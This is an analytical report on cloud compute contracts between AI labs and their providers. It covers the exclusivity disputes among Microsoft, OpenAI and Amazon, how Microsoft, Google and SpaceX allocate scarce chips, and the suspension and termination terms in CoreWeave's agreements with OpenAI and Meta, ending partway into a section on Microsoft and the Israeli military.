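In a stateless call, the customer's software sends the model text and gets an answer, and the service remembers nothing afterward. To continue the conversation, the software has to send the earlier messages again. A stateful service stores the history, the user's identity and any unfinished work, so an agent can return to a task days later. Businesses want this for long projects, so the stateful product was likely to be valuable, and OpenAI believed it could sell the product through Amazon.

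By March, Microsoft was considering suing Amazon and OpenAI, according to a Financial Times account based on unnamed sources and relayed by Tanna (2026) in *Microsoft considers legal action over $50 billion Amazon-OpenAI cloud deal, FT reports*. Microsoft executives reportedly believed that the two companies' plan was unworkable and would violate the spirit of Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI, if not its letter. In public, Microsoft repeated the joint statement's sentence about stateless APIs, in a reply quoted by Carey (2026) in *Microsoft Considers Legal Action Over $50 Billion Amazon-OpenAI Cloud Deal*. It also said it was confident that OpenAI would meet its obligations, according to Business Today's *Microsoft weighs legal action over OpenAI-AWS deal* (2026).

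Microsoft's best argument was that a stateful service still works by making stateless calls to a model. A language model keeps no memory between requests, so other software stores an agent's past work and passes the relevant parts to the model each time. If the contract covered those calls, they had to run on Azure, whatever Amazon built around them.

OpenAI responded that it could make new products with other companies as long as it did not offer them primarily as an API, Turner reported in *Microsoft, Amazon Clash Over OpenAI Cloud Rights*. On this view, Amazon's customers would be renting a complete working environment for agents, not buying access to the model itself, even though the environment calls the model constantly.

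Network World's *OpenAI’s $50B AWS deal puts its Microsoft alliance to the test* (2026) quoted the analyst Scott Bickley, who pointed out that Microsoft would be paid for the usage if Frontier only coordinated requests to a model on Azure. That arrangement could have settled the matter, but InfoQ (2026) reported that companies buying Frontier through Amazon would run inference on Bedrock, while those buying directly from OpenAI would use Azure. If so, Amazon would be running inference that Microsoft could claim.

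The joint statement had weakened that claim. In October the companies had reserved "API products" for Azure, without the word "stateless". In the February statement, Microsoft accepted the narrower term and agreed that the contract had always allowed collaborations like the one with Amazon. But the companies also affirmed Microsoft's exclusive license to OpenAI's models, which Microsoft could have used to object to Amazon running them. A court would have relied on the contract, which is confidential, and it is not clear from the published wording which side would have won.

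Foley reports that Microsoft did not sue, and in April the companies removed the restriction they had been arguing about, so no court had to decide the dispute.

### The end of exclusive sales

On April 27, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it could now serve all its products to customers on any cloud. Microsoft kept its license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the license was no longer exclusive.

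Until then, Microsoft had paid OpenAI a share of its revenue from reselling OpenAI products, and OpenAI had paid Microsoft a share of its own revenue. Microsoft stopped paying its share in exchange for giving up exclusivity, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). OpenAI's payments continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap. They no longer end if OpenAI reaches AGI, which makes Microsoft's income more predictable.

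The next day, Amazon announced plans to host OpenAI's models. Google followed in October, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Models Are Now On All Three Major US Cloud Platforms* (2026). Google's business customers can count purchases of OpenAI models toward the amounts they have already committed to spend on its cloud. When the API was exclusive to Azure, they would have had to pay for the models on top of those commitments.

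### What does "first on Azure" mean?

Microsoft's remaining privilege is that OpenAI's products will ship first on Azure. The companies have not said how long the head start lasts, whether a simultaneous release counts as first, or whether the promise covers every update to a model or only new products. Amazon's one-day turnaround in April does not show how long the head start is, because it concerned models that Azure customers already had.

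The exception is no clearer. Azure comes first "unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities". Microsoft published the same wording, though the contract itself may be clearer. Read literally, both conditions have to hold, so OpenAI would have to wait if Microsoft could support a new product but chose not to. Foley paraphrases the exception as applying when Microsoft is "unable or unwilling", which would let OpenAI go to Amazon first in either case. The second reading makes more commercial sense, since a lab is unlikely to let a provider block a release by doing nothing.

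Amazon also has an exclusive right to distribute Frontier, which OpenAI and Microsoft did not mention in April. If that right is still in force, Microsoft is not allowed to resell a product that is supposed to reach its cloud first. OpenAI can keep both promises by selling Frontier directly and hosting it on Azure, as it said in February that it would.

### Anthropic's "primary" provider

Anthropic buys compute from all three hyperscalers and sells its models through all three, but it calls AWS, Amazon's cloud business, its primary provider. When it announced a larger deal with Amazon in April 2026, Anthropic wrote that it would "continue to choose AWS as our primary training and cloud provider" for its most critical work, and Amazon used nearly the same words. "Choose" suggests that Anthropic could reverse the decision. Neither company said that "primary" meant a specific share of training,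 a number of chips or a ban on other suppliers.

Anthropic has made a large spending commitment to Amazon that covers several generations of Amazon's Trainium chips, and it may buy later generations as they appear. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, called this a commitment to run Anthropic's models on Trainium for the next decade. Anthropic was already using more than a million Trainium2 chips. Software written for Trainium takes effort to move to other chips, so the deal probably ties some of Anthropic's engineering to Amazon as well as its money.

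The minimums that Sean took from Anthropic's prospectus are higher for Google than for Amazon, and the Google contract ends almost three years sooner, so "primary" does not mean the largest commitment. It might refer to where Anthropic trains its most important models, or it might be mainly a courtesy to a long-standing partner and investor.

The cloud contracts could show which, but they are not among the 33 exhibits to Anthropic's October prospectus described in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Those exhibits do include agreements under which Amazon will invest more as Anthropic reaches certain capacity milestones. These terms may reward Anthropic for using Amazon's machines, though the capacity amounts are redacted.

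Whatever the title requires, it has not kept Anthropic from buying from many suppliers. In *Adding it Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared the prospectus with other companies' filings and found eighteen ties between Anthropic and its suppliers, investors and hosts, counting a company twice if it both invests and supplies. One is with Akamai, an internet infrastructure company to which Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion.

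Anthropic also avoided OpenAI's difficulty reaching customers on other clouds. In April it said Claude was the only frontier model available on all three of the largest clouds, which remained true until OpenAI's models reached Google in October. But having several suppliers did not protect Anthropic from shortages. In the same announcement, it acknowledged that rapid growth had made its service slower and less reliable at busy times.

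### Limits that labs place on providers

Labs can demand exclusivity too. The simplest way is to reserve capacity, which may be a whole site. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, an investor commentary, describes Anthropic as having exclusive access to Colossus 1, a SpaceX data center.

A limit on whom the provider may serve goes further, because it covers machines that the lab isn't paying for. Cerebras, which makes unusually large AI chips and rents out computing time on them, would be an obvious candidate for such a limit. Cerebras said in its May 2026 prospectus that OpenAI had agreed in January to a deal worth more than $20 billion for 750 megawatts of its computing capacity. The two companies will also design future models and chips to suit each other, and OpenAI might not want a competitor to benefit from that work.

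In March, however, Cerebras began a partnership with Amazon to offer its computing through Amazon's cloud, which it hopes will reach "every startup, AI native, and enterprise company". Its deal with OpenAI therefore can't ban it from serving all other customers, but could still include a narrower restriction, such as a ban on supplying a few named labs.

A lab could also shut out its rivals without such a clause by ordering most of what a small supplier can produce. The effect would last only until the supplier had expanded enough to serve the rivals too.

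The Microsoft agreement is the clearest published example of a lab limiting a provider. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that Microsoft could "now independently pursue AGI", alone or with other companies, which implies that the earlier terms had restricted this. Microsoft still faced a limit if it used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before anyone had declared it, because the models could not exceed set compute thresholds. OpenAI described these thresholds as far above the compute used to train the leading models of the time, so they probably did not affect Microsoft's short-term plans. The April 2026 announcement does not mention them.

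### Is exclusivity worth its cost?

The main argument for exclusivity is that it can persuade a provider to make investments it would otherwise avoid. A supercomputer designed around one lab's work may be hard to rent to anyone else, so a provider will hesitate to build it if the lab can leave for a cheaper rival. The argument also applies to joint engineering. OpenAI and Amazon plan to train their stateful environments to run best on Amazon's machines, and Amazon would gain less from this work if every other cloud could offer the result.

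Microsoft's early investment fits this argument. In 2020 the company announced a supercomputer that it ranked among the world's five most powerful. It then built several more, and it credited these systems with training the models behind ChatGPT. Nobody can show that Microsoft would have refused to build them without exclusive rights. But in 2019 OpenAI had no product whose revenue could pay for them, so its future business was one of the few things it had to offer.

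The argument for exclusivity is weaker when a lab can commit to a minimum spend. That commitment also assures the provider that its investment will pay off, but it leaves the lab free to go elsewhere when the provider has no spare machines. Microsoft and OpenAI made roughly this exchange of exclusivity for a spending commitment in October 2025.

Even a very large provider can run short of capacity. In June 2026, *Microsoft forced to turn to AWS to boost GitHub cloud capacity* (Hale, 2026) reported that Microsoft had sought extra capacity from Amazon for GitHub, its service for storing and sharing code, because demand was growing too fast for Azure. A lab with no right to turn to another provider would be in a difficult position if the same thing happened to it. OpenAI also needs far more capacity than GitHub. Bickley put OpenAI's forecast demand at 250 gigawatts, fifty times the maximum in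 Anthropic's April deal with Amazon. Even if OpenAI needs only a fraction of that, it could hardly expect one company to build it all.

Exclusive sales do a different kind of harm, which affects customers and rival clouds as well as the lab. Businesses often prefer to buy AI from the cloud that already holds their data. Two weeks before the April agreement, OpenAI's revenue chief, Denise Dresser, told staff that the Microsoft partnership had been essential to the company's success but had "limited our ability to meet enterprises where they are". For many of them, Dresser wrote, that was Amazon's Bedrock, according to Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026). Dresser was promoting the new Amazon partnership at the time, but OpenAI then gave up its revenue share from Microsoft to end the restriction, which suggests it thought the lost sales were substantial.

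Customers may still find it hard to switch clouds, even though several now sell the same models. Bickley warned that a business using Frontier through Amazon would store its data with Amazon and come to depend on Amazon's software to direct its agents. The longer those agents ran important parts of the business, the more it would cost to move them, even if every other large cloud sold OpenAI's models.

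## Who decides whose work runs first?

OpenAI and Anthropic can now buy compute from almost any provider, but when every provider is short of chips, the labs still have to wait. A provider decides which customer receives each new block of machines. After delivery, whoever runs the scheduler (the software that assigns jobs to machines) decides which job goes first and which must stop to make room. A lab can control the scheduler completely and still depend on its provider for every additional machine, which is roughly OpenAI's position under its agreement with CoreWeave.

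### What OpenAI controls on CoreWeave's machines

OpenAI decides which jobs run first on the machines it reserves from CoreWeave. It has exclusive use of them, and because the service is bare metal, it installs its own scheduler. If ChatGPT suddenly needs more machines, OpenAI can stop a research experiment to free them without asking CoreWeave.

The published text gives CoreWeave no right to take back reserved machines because another customer wants them. It describes CoreWeave preparing OpenAI's servers for a new customer, but only after CoreWeave has ended the contract for cause and a final period of service has passed. OpenAI has exclusive use of the machines it reserves, but not of those it rents on demand.

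A provider with no right to interrupt a job could still slow it down by changing the equipment. At Colossus 1, SpaceX's data center in Memphis, a mixture of chip designs made it hard for the company to train its own AI model, Grok, according to Huxiu's *SpaceX与Anthropic和谷歌签署超700亿美元算力租赁协议* (2026).

OpenAI has some protection against this besides its veto over changes to the technical specifications. Even when CoreWeave replaces a part with a similar one, the replacement must not delay delivery or make the service slower, less secure or less available.

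Maintenance is the main routine reason for CoreWeave to stop a running job. It must give at least five business days' notice of a planned maintenance window and at least 24 hours' notice of planned critical maintenance. It must also use its best efforts to do the work when OpenAI is less busy. Another clause refers to planned outages that both companies have agreed on, so OpenAI appears to have some say over the timing. The maximum length of an outage is in the unpublished service-level exhibit.

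The agreement defines a "hardware failure" as a machine breaking down, or a bug disabling one, for reasons outside CoreWeave's reasonable control. The published body of the agreement never uses the term again. It probably matters in the service-level exhibit, which may excuse CoreWeave for some of the time a broken machine is out of service.

CoreWeave would also struggle to rank OpenAI's jobs by importance. It can tell that a block of machines is busy, but the limits on what it may read and record keep it from knowing whether they are training a new model or answering users' questions.

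OpenAI can move idle machines between its teams, but because of the limits on resale, it needs CoreWeave's agreement to lend them to another lab in exchange for capacity later.

None of these rights helps OpenAI get more machines. Even its right to request new features covers what the service does, not how much OpenAI may buy. To buy more, OpenAI needs CoreWeave to sign a new order form. The published text does not give OpenAI priority over CoreWeave's other customers, though an order form or a redacted passage could contain an option to expand.

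### How a lab rations its own machines

Once a lab controls the scheduler, it has to make the unpopular choices itself. In 2026, Anthropic introduced peak-hour restrictions on Claude subscriptions. Work done between 5 a.m. and 11 a.m. Pacific time used up more of a subscriber's allowance (Alderson, 2026, *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*). The restrictions were meant to move some demand from these hours, when Europeans and Americans are both at work, to quieter ones, but Alderson noted that this has a limited effect for a company growing as fast as Anthropic.

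The shortage continued into the autumn. The technology analyst Nick Patience cited a November survey by the research firm Futurum in which 62% of companies using Claude said that rate limits, capacity caps or plan allowances had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days. The figure was 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Google's Gemini. Anthropic may have set some of those limits to protect its profits, so the survey is only a rough measure of the company's compute shortage.

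### When Amazon and Google may take a machine back

Amazon and Google publish standard terms for customers who don't negotiate their own contracts. Those terms show what a customer gives up by accepting interruptible capacity. The terms below were in effect in 2025.

| Service | When the provider may reclaim the machine | Usual warning |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, AI chips reserved for a fixed period (Capacity Blocks) | At the end of the booking | Amazon starts shutting machines down 30 minutes before the end |
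| Amazon, interruptible (Spot) | Whenever Amazon needs the capacity, or when the price rises above the customer's chosen maximum | Two minutes |
| Google, AI chips reserved for a fixed period | At the end of the booking; Google may also stop a machine for maintenance | The customer knows the end date; notice of maintenance varies by machine |
| Google, interruptible (Spot) | At any time | Up to 30 seconds |

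With a reservation, a customer is in effect paying the provider not to preempt its work. Hardware can still fail under either arrangement.

A frontier lab's contract may differ considerably from these public terms. In 2025 an Amazon Capacity Block could contain at most 64 machines, usually 512 chips, whereas Anthropic was using more than a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips by April 2026. Labs that buy on this scale negotiate their own terms, and may get stronger promises than the public ones or accept weaker ones for a lower price.

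### What an interruption costs a 10,000-chip training run

Suppose a lab is training a model on 10,000 chips that have to work in step. The lab saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, every 30 minutes, and restarting from one takes 10 minutes. It keeps a few spare machines in its reservation.

If a job running on 10,000 chips is interrupted 20 minutes after its last checkpoint, it loses about 3,333 chip-hours of work. A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour.

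| What happens | Work lost (chip-hours) | Time spent idle (chip-hours) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved: the provider carries out maintenance it has announced | None, because the lab saves first | 1,667 | 1,667 |
| Reserved: a machine breaks and the lab switches to a spare | 3,333 | 1,667 | 5,000 |
| Interruptible: the provider takes 1,000 chips for six hours | 3,333 | 55,667 | 59,000 |

The lab loses 5,000 chip-hours to the breakdown even though it has exclusive use of its machines. Huxiu reported that Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for about 110,000 Nvidia chips and related equipment. At that rate, roughly $11.50 per chip-hour, the breakdown would cost around $57,000.

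Breakdowns are also frequent at this scale. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 chips. At the same rate, a run on 10,000 chips would stop about once every five hours. A reservation protects the lab from losing its machines to other customers, but the lab still needs good checkpoints and quick repairs.

In the interruptible case, nearly all the lost time comes from waiting. Even if the lab saved its work during the two-minute warning, the other 9,000 chips would stand idle for six hours until the provider returned the missing thousand. If its software can divide the work among fewer chips, the lab could avoid most of this wait by restarting on the 9,000, and the run would continue at about nine-tenths of its normal speed.

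Interruptible capacity can still be the cheaper choice. If it cost 60% less than reserved capacity, a lab could waste up to 60% of its chip-hours and still pay no more for the same work. But with that much waste, a training run that should take 30 days would take 75. For a lab trying to release a model before its competitors, the delay would probably matter more than any savings.

### Who gets the next machines?

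A lab waiting for new machines depends on the provider's decisions as well as its promises. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the hyperscalers could "prioritize their own compute needs". This warning matters most for machines the lab does not have yet, because a provider that opens a new data center may want the same chips for its own products. Forlini reports that Anthropic also described the market for compute as "intensely competitive".

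The prospectus also warns that these suppliers may gain insight into Anthropic's business. That risk exists even before they switch on a machine. Because Anthropic contracts for compute so far ahead, its orders indicate how fast it expects to grow, and perhaps when it hopes to train a larger model. Limits on collecting usage data don't prevent this, since the supplier has to see the order to fill it.

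A confidentiality clause can help limit how a cloud provider uses what it knows about a lab's orders. The OpenAI–CoreWeave agreement treats the terms of each order form as confidential and limits each company's use of the other's confidential information mainly to carrying out the contract. Anthropic may have similar promises from the hyperscalers, but it would be hard to prove that a rival's executives had ignored what they knew about Anthropic's orders when they planned their own products.

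The priority clauses of the largest contracts are not public, so nobody outside the companies can tell whether Google must deliver Anthropic's machines before it supplies its own researchers, or whether Microsoft may delay delivering capacity to OpenAI in order to serve its own products. In their announcements, the companies promise several gigawatts or name a "primary provider", but they don't specify who waits when capacity is short. Compensation for late delivery would give a provider some reason to put the lab first, but those terms are also unpublished.

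Neoclouds such as CoreWeave have no frontier models of their own that need their chips, but they have to choose among customers and wait for their own suppliers. Patience reported in November 2026 that Lambda had missed a deadline to secure the lease on which its $34.9 billion contract with Anthropic depends, so Anthropic may now terminate the contract. In the same week, Nvidia said its support for neoclouds would be "disciplined and selective", with commitments that apply only once a neocloud has its own financing and working capacity. A lab with high priority at a neocloud may still wait a long time if the neocloud has low priority with its suppliers.

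### How Microsoft and Google divide their chips

Executives at Microsoft and Google have told investors a fair amount about how they divide scarce chips. They were describing allocation across the whole company, not under any one contract, but their accounts show what other demands compete with a lab's order.

Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said on an October 29, 2025 call that Azure was bearing most of the shortage (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft was prioritizing its Copilot assistant for office software, its security products and GitHub, according to a summary in Statementdog's *微軟 (MSFT) 2026 Q1 法說會逐字稿*. "We know we're behind," Hood said (quoted in Directions on Microsoft, 2025). The company planned to increase its AI capacity by 80% that fiscal year.

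Hood gave a fuller account on Microsoft's next call, on January 28, 2026. Microsoft first used new chips to meet growing demand for its own applications, including the office and GitHub versions of Copilot. It then allocated chips to research and product development, and the rest went to Azure customers. Azure's revenue had grown 39% over the year, and Hood said that growth would have been "over 40" if Azure had received all the chips that came online in the previous two quarters. Because she gave only a lower bound, Azure could have lost one percentage point of growth or considerably more.

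Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, defended the policy by saying "we don't want to maximize just one business of ours". He thinks a customer who buys Copilot is worth as much to Microsoft as one who rents machines, and may bring in more profit over time. This makes sense for Microsoft's shareholders, but it confirms that a company renting from Azure competes with Microsoft's own products for chips.

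OpenAI may not have been at the back of this line. Hood also said on the January call that Microsoft's contracts with some of its largest customers covered the chips' entire useful life. Microsoft may set those chips aside before it divides the rest. If so, the customers who waited were mainly those without long contracts. Hood did not explain how the two statements fit together.

Microsoft can also quickly change how it divides its capacity. In the last quarter of 2025, it freed capacity by running its machines more efficiently and moved some of it to Azure within the same quarter. Azure's revenue grew 48% in the quarter that ended in September 2026, according to AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*. The report lists extra capacity for customers as one reason that revenue from Foundry, Microsoft's service for building on AI models, had more than tripled. Those customers were mostly buying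 the use of models, so the extra capacity doesn't show that labs got their machines any sooner.

Google sets its priorities differently. In Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), held on April 29, an analyst asked Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, how Google chose between internal and external projects. Pichai replied that Google started with what its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, needed to develop frontier models, then planned for Search, YouTube and its cloud business. The cloud business would have earned more if Google had had enough capacity to meet demand.

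For Anthropic, this conflict is more direct than the one at Microsoft, because Google DeepMind makes Gemini, which competes with Claude. But Alphabet said on March 3, 2026 that about half or slightly more of its machine-learning compute that year would go to the cloud business. Some of that compute runs Gemini for Google's business customers, so the share available to outside labs is smaller. As with Microsoft, capacity that Google has already promised to Anthropic may be fixed before the planning starts.

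A lab can remove some of its machines from this process by buying the chips. Google has begun to sell TPUs to selected customers for use in their own data centers, and Pichai said that frontier labs were among those interested. Google can no longer reassign these chips to Gemini once it has delivered them. The lab still has to wait for Google to supply the chips, and it must pay to house and run them.

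### Why SpaceX rents chips to its rivals

SpaceX became an AI developer in February 2026 when it merged with xAI, the lab that makes Grok. In May it agreed to rent most of Colossus 1 to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, although Grok competes with Claude.

Renting Colossus 1 to Anthropic had little effect on Grok at first. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, cited a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had run into communication delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centers. It had moved Grok's training to a newer site, Colossus 2, and much of Colossus 1 was idle. According to Huxiu, Musk called the rental short-term and said that SpaceX might take the capacity back.

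By November SpaceX was giving its paying tenants a higher priority. *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Faisal, 2026) cites a New York Times report, based on three unnamed people, that Musk had told staff to care most about how much money each chip earned. Anthropic was due to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivered all the capacity Anthropic had ordered, which SpaceX expected to do in December. Rent from Anthropic and Google already made up more than half of SpaceX's revenue.

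Musk warned SpaceX's own engineers that wasting chips was a firing offense and put some internal projects aside, including the image generator Grok Imagine, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *'Sell compute because we can’t compete'*. Google has its own chips and cloud, but Musk said it was meanwhile asking to rent more compute from SpaceX, as reported by Kowalski (2026), in *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*.

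SpaceX is the clearest case of a provider favoring outside labs over its own, apparently because those labs pay more than Grok earns. If a better version of Grok could earn more than they pay, SpaceX would have a motive to reclaim the machines. Its agreements with Anthropic would not prevent that for long, since either side can end them on 90 days' notice.

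## When may a provider switch a lab off?

CoreWeave has much less freedom to drop OpenAI than SpaceX has to drop Anthropic. CoreWeave may suspend service only on grounds listed in its contract with OpenAI, and it may not terminate the contract over objections to what OpenAI or its users do with the machines.

### When CoreWeave may suspend OpenAI

Section 2(d) of CoreWeave's May 2025 agreement with OpenAI starts from a ban. CoreWeave may not suspend OpenAI's access "at any time for any reason" except those the agreement names. The section itself allows four:

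- a court or law-enforcement order that expressly requires a suspension;
- a binding demand from a regulator with authority over CoreWeave;
- a planned outage that both companies have agreed on;
- an event outside CoreWeave's control, such as a flood.

OpenAI can also request a suspension under the unpublished security standards, and might do so if an intruder got into its systems.

A suspension may last only as long as its cause requires, and CoreWeave has to tell OpenAI what it knows about that cause. OpenAI owes no fees while the service is off, unless the suspension is due to a court order or regulator's demand that results solely from OpenAI's breach of the contract.

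Section 11(a) adds a fifth ground: CoreWeave may suspend OpenAI for not paying fees that are due and undisputed, but only after giving notice and time to pay. CoreWeave therefore cannot use a suspension to collect a charge that OpenAI is contesting in good faith. But if OpenAI thinks CoreWeave owes it money, such as compensation for a security breach, it may not deduct that amount from its next payment.

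OpenAI must also notify CoreWeave if it cannot pay its fees or expects to be unable to within the next four months. CoreWeave has redacted the text that follows, which might give it further rights at that point.

The published list does not include emergency repairs or threats to the provider's own network, two grounds that providers usually want. If an attack spread from OpenAI's machines to other parts of CoreWeave's system, CoreWeave could argue that the attack was beyond its control. Under the agreement, though, that excuse applies only to unforeseeable events that CoreWeave could not reasonably work around and that its own negligence did not cause.

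### Why misuse is not a reason to terminate

Cloud providers usually have an acceptable use policy, which lists what customers may not do with the service. CoreWeave's agreement with OpenAI includes one, but under section 9(c), CoreWeave "shall not have the right to terminate" if OpenAI or its users break the policy or use the service unlawfully. Its "sole remedy" is an indemnity, which is a promise to cover the costs if someone else brings a claim.

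Suppose criminals used ChatGPT, running on CoreWeave's machines, to defraud people. If the victims sued CoreWeave, OpenAI would have to take over the defense and pay any damages. The agreement caps most of what the two companies can owe each other, but not this indemnity. If the victims sued only OpenAI, or nobody sued, CoreWeave would have no claim under the indemnity and would have to keep the service running.

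The clause makes sense for a customer like OpenAI. A company with hundreds of millions of users cannot stop all of them from breaking a rule. If CoreWeave could terminate over any serious violation, it could probably find one whenever another customer offered a higher price, and OpenAI's reservation would be worth much less.

But the same protection applies if OpenAI itself misuses the machines. If CoreWeave's engineers believed that OpenAI was using the machines to build something dangerous, the published text would not let CoreWeave stop the work on its own judgment. It could tell the authorities and wait for an order, but it would have little evidence because it is not allowed to look at what OpenAI is running.

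CoreWeave might try to get around section 9(c) by citing a different breach. The section preserves each company's right to terminate the agreement "in accordance with its terms", and a material violation of the data-protection terms, for example, is a material breach. If an unlawful use also violated those terms, CoreWeave could say it was terminating over the data violation. OpenAI would answer that section 9(c) applies despite anything to the contrary in the agreement. OpenAI's argument seems stronger, since CoreWeave's reading would leave section 9(c) with little effect. The drafters also seem to have deliberately left the acceptable use policy off the list of documents whose violation is a material breach, since they named it in the sentence just before.

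### How CoreWeave can end the contract

Section 10(b) lets either company terminate for insolvency or for a material breach that the other side has not fixed in time. The published text contains no right to terminate for convenience, so CoreWeave cannot leave just because it has found a better customer.

As written, the insolvency ground would let CoreWeave terminate as soon as OpenAI became the subject of a bankruptcy petition, even one filed by a creditor, without giving OpenAI time to resolve the problem. CoreWeave might not be able to use this right, because US bankruptcy law generally overrides clauses that end a contract just because one party has gone bankrupt. CoreWeave might then have to keep serving OpenAI while it reorganized, as long as OpenAI paid for the service it used.

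Almost every time limit that would show how quickly CoreWeave can act is missing from the public copy.

| Event | Time in the agreement |
|---|---|
| OpenAI receives notice of an unpaid bill and must pay to avoid suspension | Redacted |
| A company must fix a material breach to avoid termination | Redacted; a company that is making its best efforts can get an extension, also redacted |
| OpenAI must pay an overdue bill to avoid termination | Redacted, with no extension |
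| CoreWeave must keep serving OpenAI after termination | Redacted minimum and maximum |
| CoreWeave must warn OpenAI of the date when that final service ends | At least two weeks |

The number of days OpenAI has to pay an overdue bill matters most if it is short of money. It might be able to raise the money from investors in 60 days, but it could hardly arrange a loan in five.

### What happens to the machines after termination

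CoreWeave must continue the service for a transition period after either company ends the contract, so that OpenAI can move its work. OpenAI may shorten the minimum period, but it cannot refuse the service to avoid paying for it. If CoreWeave terminates because OpenAI has not paid, it has to provide the transition service only on a condition that it has redacted, probably some assurance of payment.

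When the period ends, CoreWeave may sell the machines or set them up for a new customer, after removing OpenAI's technology and confidential information. It must use its best efforts to find a buyer or new customer, though it need not accept commercially unreasonable terms. It must deduct the proceeds from what OpenAI owes. If OpenAI thinks CoreWeave is not trying hard enough, the two chief executives have to agree on how much effort is appropriate.

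The credit should reduce OpenAI's bill considerably if chips are scarce. CoreWeave has redacted the sum due after a termination for non-payment, so it is not known how much OpenAI would owe before the credit.

### What if CoreWeave broke the contract?

CoreWeave controls the building and the power supply, so it could cut OpenAI off even if it had no right to. OpenAI could then sue in New York, whose law governs the agreement. The cap on damages and the ban on claims for lost revenue do not apply to "willful misconduct", so cutting OpenAI off deliberately might appear to expose CoreWeave to enormous damages.

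New York's courts have read similar wording narrowly. In *Metropolitan Life v. Noble Lowndes* (1994), the state's highest court decided that a cap on damages still protected a company that had deliberately broken a contract for its own economic benefit, even though the cap didn't apply to "willful acts". The court took that phrase to mean conduct intended to harm the other side. If CoreWeave gave OpenAI's machines to a higher bidder, it could argue that it did so for the money, not to harm OpenAI. It might then owe no more than the cap in its own contract, which is also redacted.

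OpenAI could ask a judge to order CoreWeave to restore the service while the case continued, but judges do not grant such orders automatically. CoreWeave's strongest reason to honor OpenAI's reservation may be commercial, since its other large customers would hardly trust their own reservations if it did not.

### Meta accepted weaker protection

CoreWeave's agreement with Meta, signed in December 2023, gives the provider much more discretion. CoreWeave may suspend Meta in its "sole discretion" for emergency maintenance or to protect the security of its network, and it may also do so in response to government orders. It may suspend Meta for late payment or for failing to keep its billing details up to date.

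Meta's agreement also has no equivalent of section 9(c). Any use that violates the acceptable use policy is a breach of the agreement, and CoreWeave may terminate if the breach is material and Meta does not fix it in time. If Meta fails to pay a certain number of times within a certain period (both redacted), CoreWeave may terminate without giving it another chance.

Meta could lose machines even if it has done nothing wrong. If someone claims that CoreWeave's service infringes their intellectual property, CoreWeave may end the affected order on 30 days' notice and refund any fees paid in advance. Under the OpenAI agreement, CoreWeave may respond to such a claim only by changing the service or getting a license.

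The published Meta agreement includes no transition period. If CoreWeave terminates because of Meta's breach, Meta owes all the remaining fees, less whatever CoreWeave earns by selling the machines or preparing them for someone else. If Meta still owed $4 billion under its orders and a new customer paid $3 billion for the same machines, Meta would owe the other $1 billion. If the new customer paid $5 billion, Meta would owe nothing, and no published term would require CoreWeave to give Meta the surplus. This would give CoreWeave a reason to look for a breach when rents were rising. Unlike the OpenAI agreement, the Meta agreement doesn't require CoreWeave to use its best efforts to find a new customer, even when rents are falling.

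Part of the difference is probably due to the services covered. OpenAI's agreement covers only bare metal, whereas Meta's also covers services in which CoreWeave runs more of the software and may share systems among customers. A security problem at one customer can then affect others, so CoreWeave has more reason to want to be able to suspend that customer quickly. OpenAI may also have had more bargaining power in 2025 than Meta had in 2023. Meta may have negotiated better protection in the order form when it ordered up to $14.2 billion of capacity under its agreement in September 2025.

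### What Amazon's standard terms allow

Customers who don't negotiate have even less protection. Under Amazon's standard cloud agreement in January 2021, Amazon could suspend a customer immediately if it determined that the customer or one of the customer's users was in breach. It could also terminate the agreement on the same grounds. Customers still owed any fees they incurred while suspended. Amazon could also end the agreement for any reason on 30 days' notice.

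The words "if it determined" let the provider act on its own view of the facts, leaving the customer to challenge the decision afterward. The reference to the customer's users would be especially dangerous for an AI lab, which sells its models to many people. Section 9(c) of the OpenAI–CoreWeave agreement protects OpenAI from this danger because it covers misuse by OpenAI's users as well as by OpenAI.

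### Parler's lawsuit against Amazon

Amazon used these powers against Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives, after the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. Amazon had been sending Parler examples of posts that encouraged violence. On January 9 it told Parler it would suspend the account, and it did so the next night. Parler went offline and sued on January 11.

Parler argued that the contract gave it 30 days to fix a breach. Amazon pointed to a separate clause that allowed it to act immediately. On January 21, Judge Barbara Rothstein refused to order Amazon to restore the service. She noted that Parler had not denied violating the agreement, and found that Parler was unlikely to win its contract claim. Parler returned with a different host in mid-February.

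The case shows that a customer on standard terms may have little time before it is switched off, and that a court may not help quickly enough. But the ruling was only preliminary, and it depended on wording that a large lab would probably negotiate. Parler was also a small customer that Amazon could easily afford to lose. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon, so Amazon would risk a great deal of revenue by treating Anthropic the same way.

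A web host is also easier to replace than a supplier of AI chips. Parler needed only ordinary servers, which many companies rent out, yet it stayed offline for about five weeks. A lab that suddenly lost hundreds of thousands of chips might not find that many for rent anywhere.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Microsoft had a dispute with a more powerful customer, the Israeli military's signals intelligence agency, Unit 8200. In August 2025, The Guardian, the Israeli–Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew outlet Local Call reported that the unit was using Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on a vast scale. Microsoft's terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

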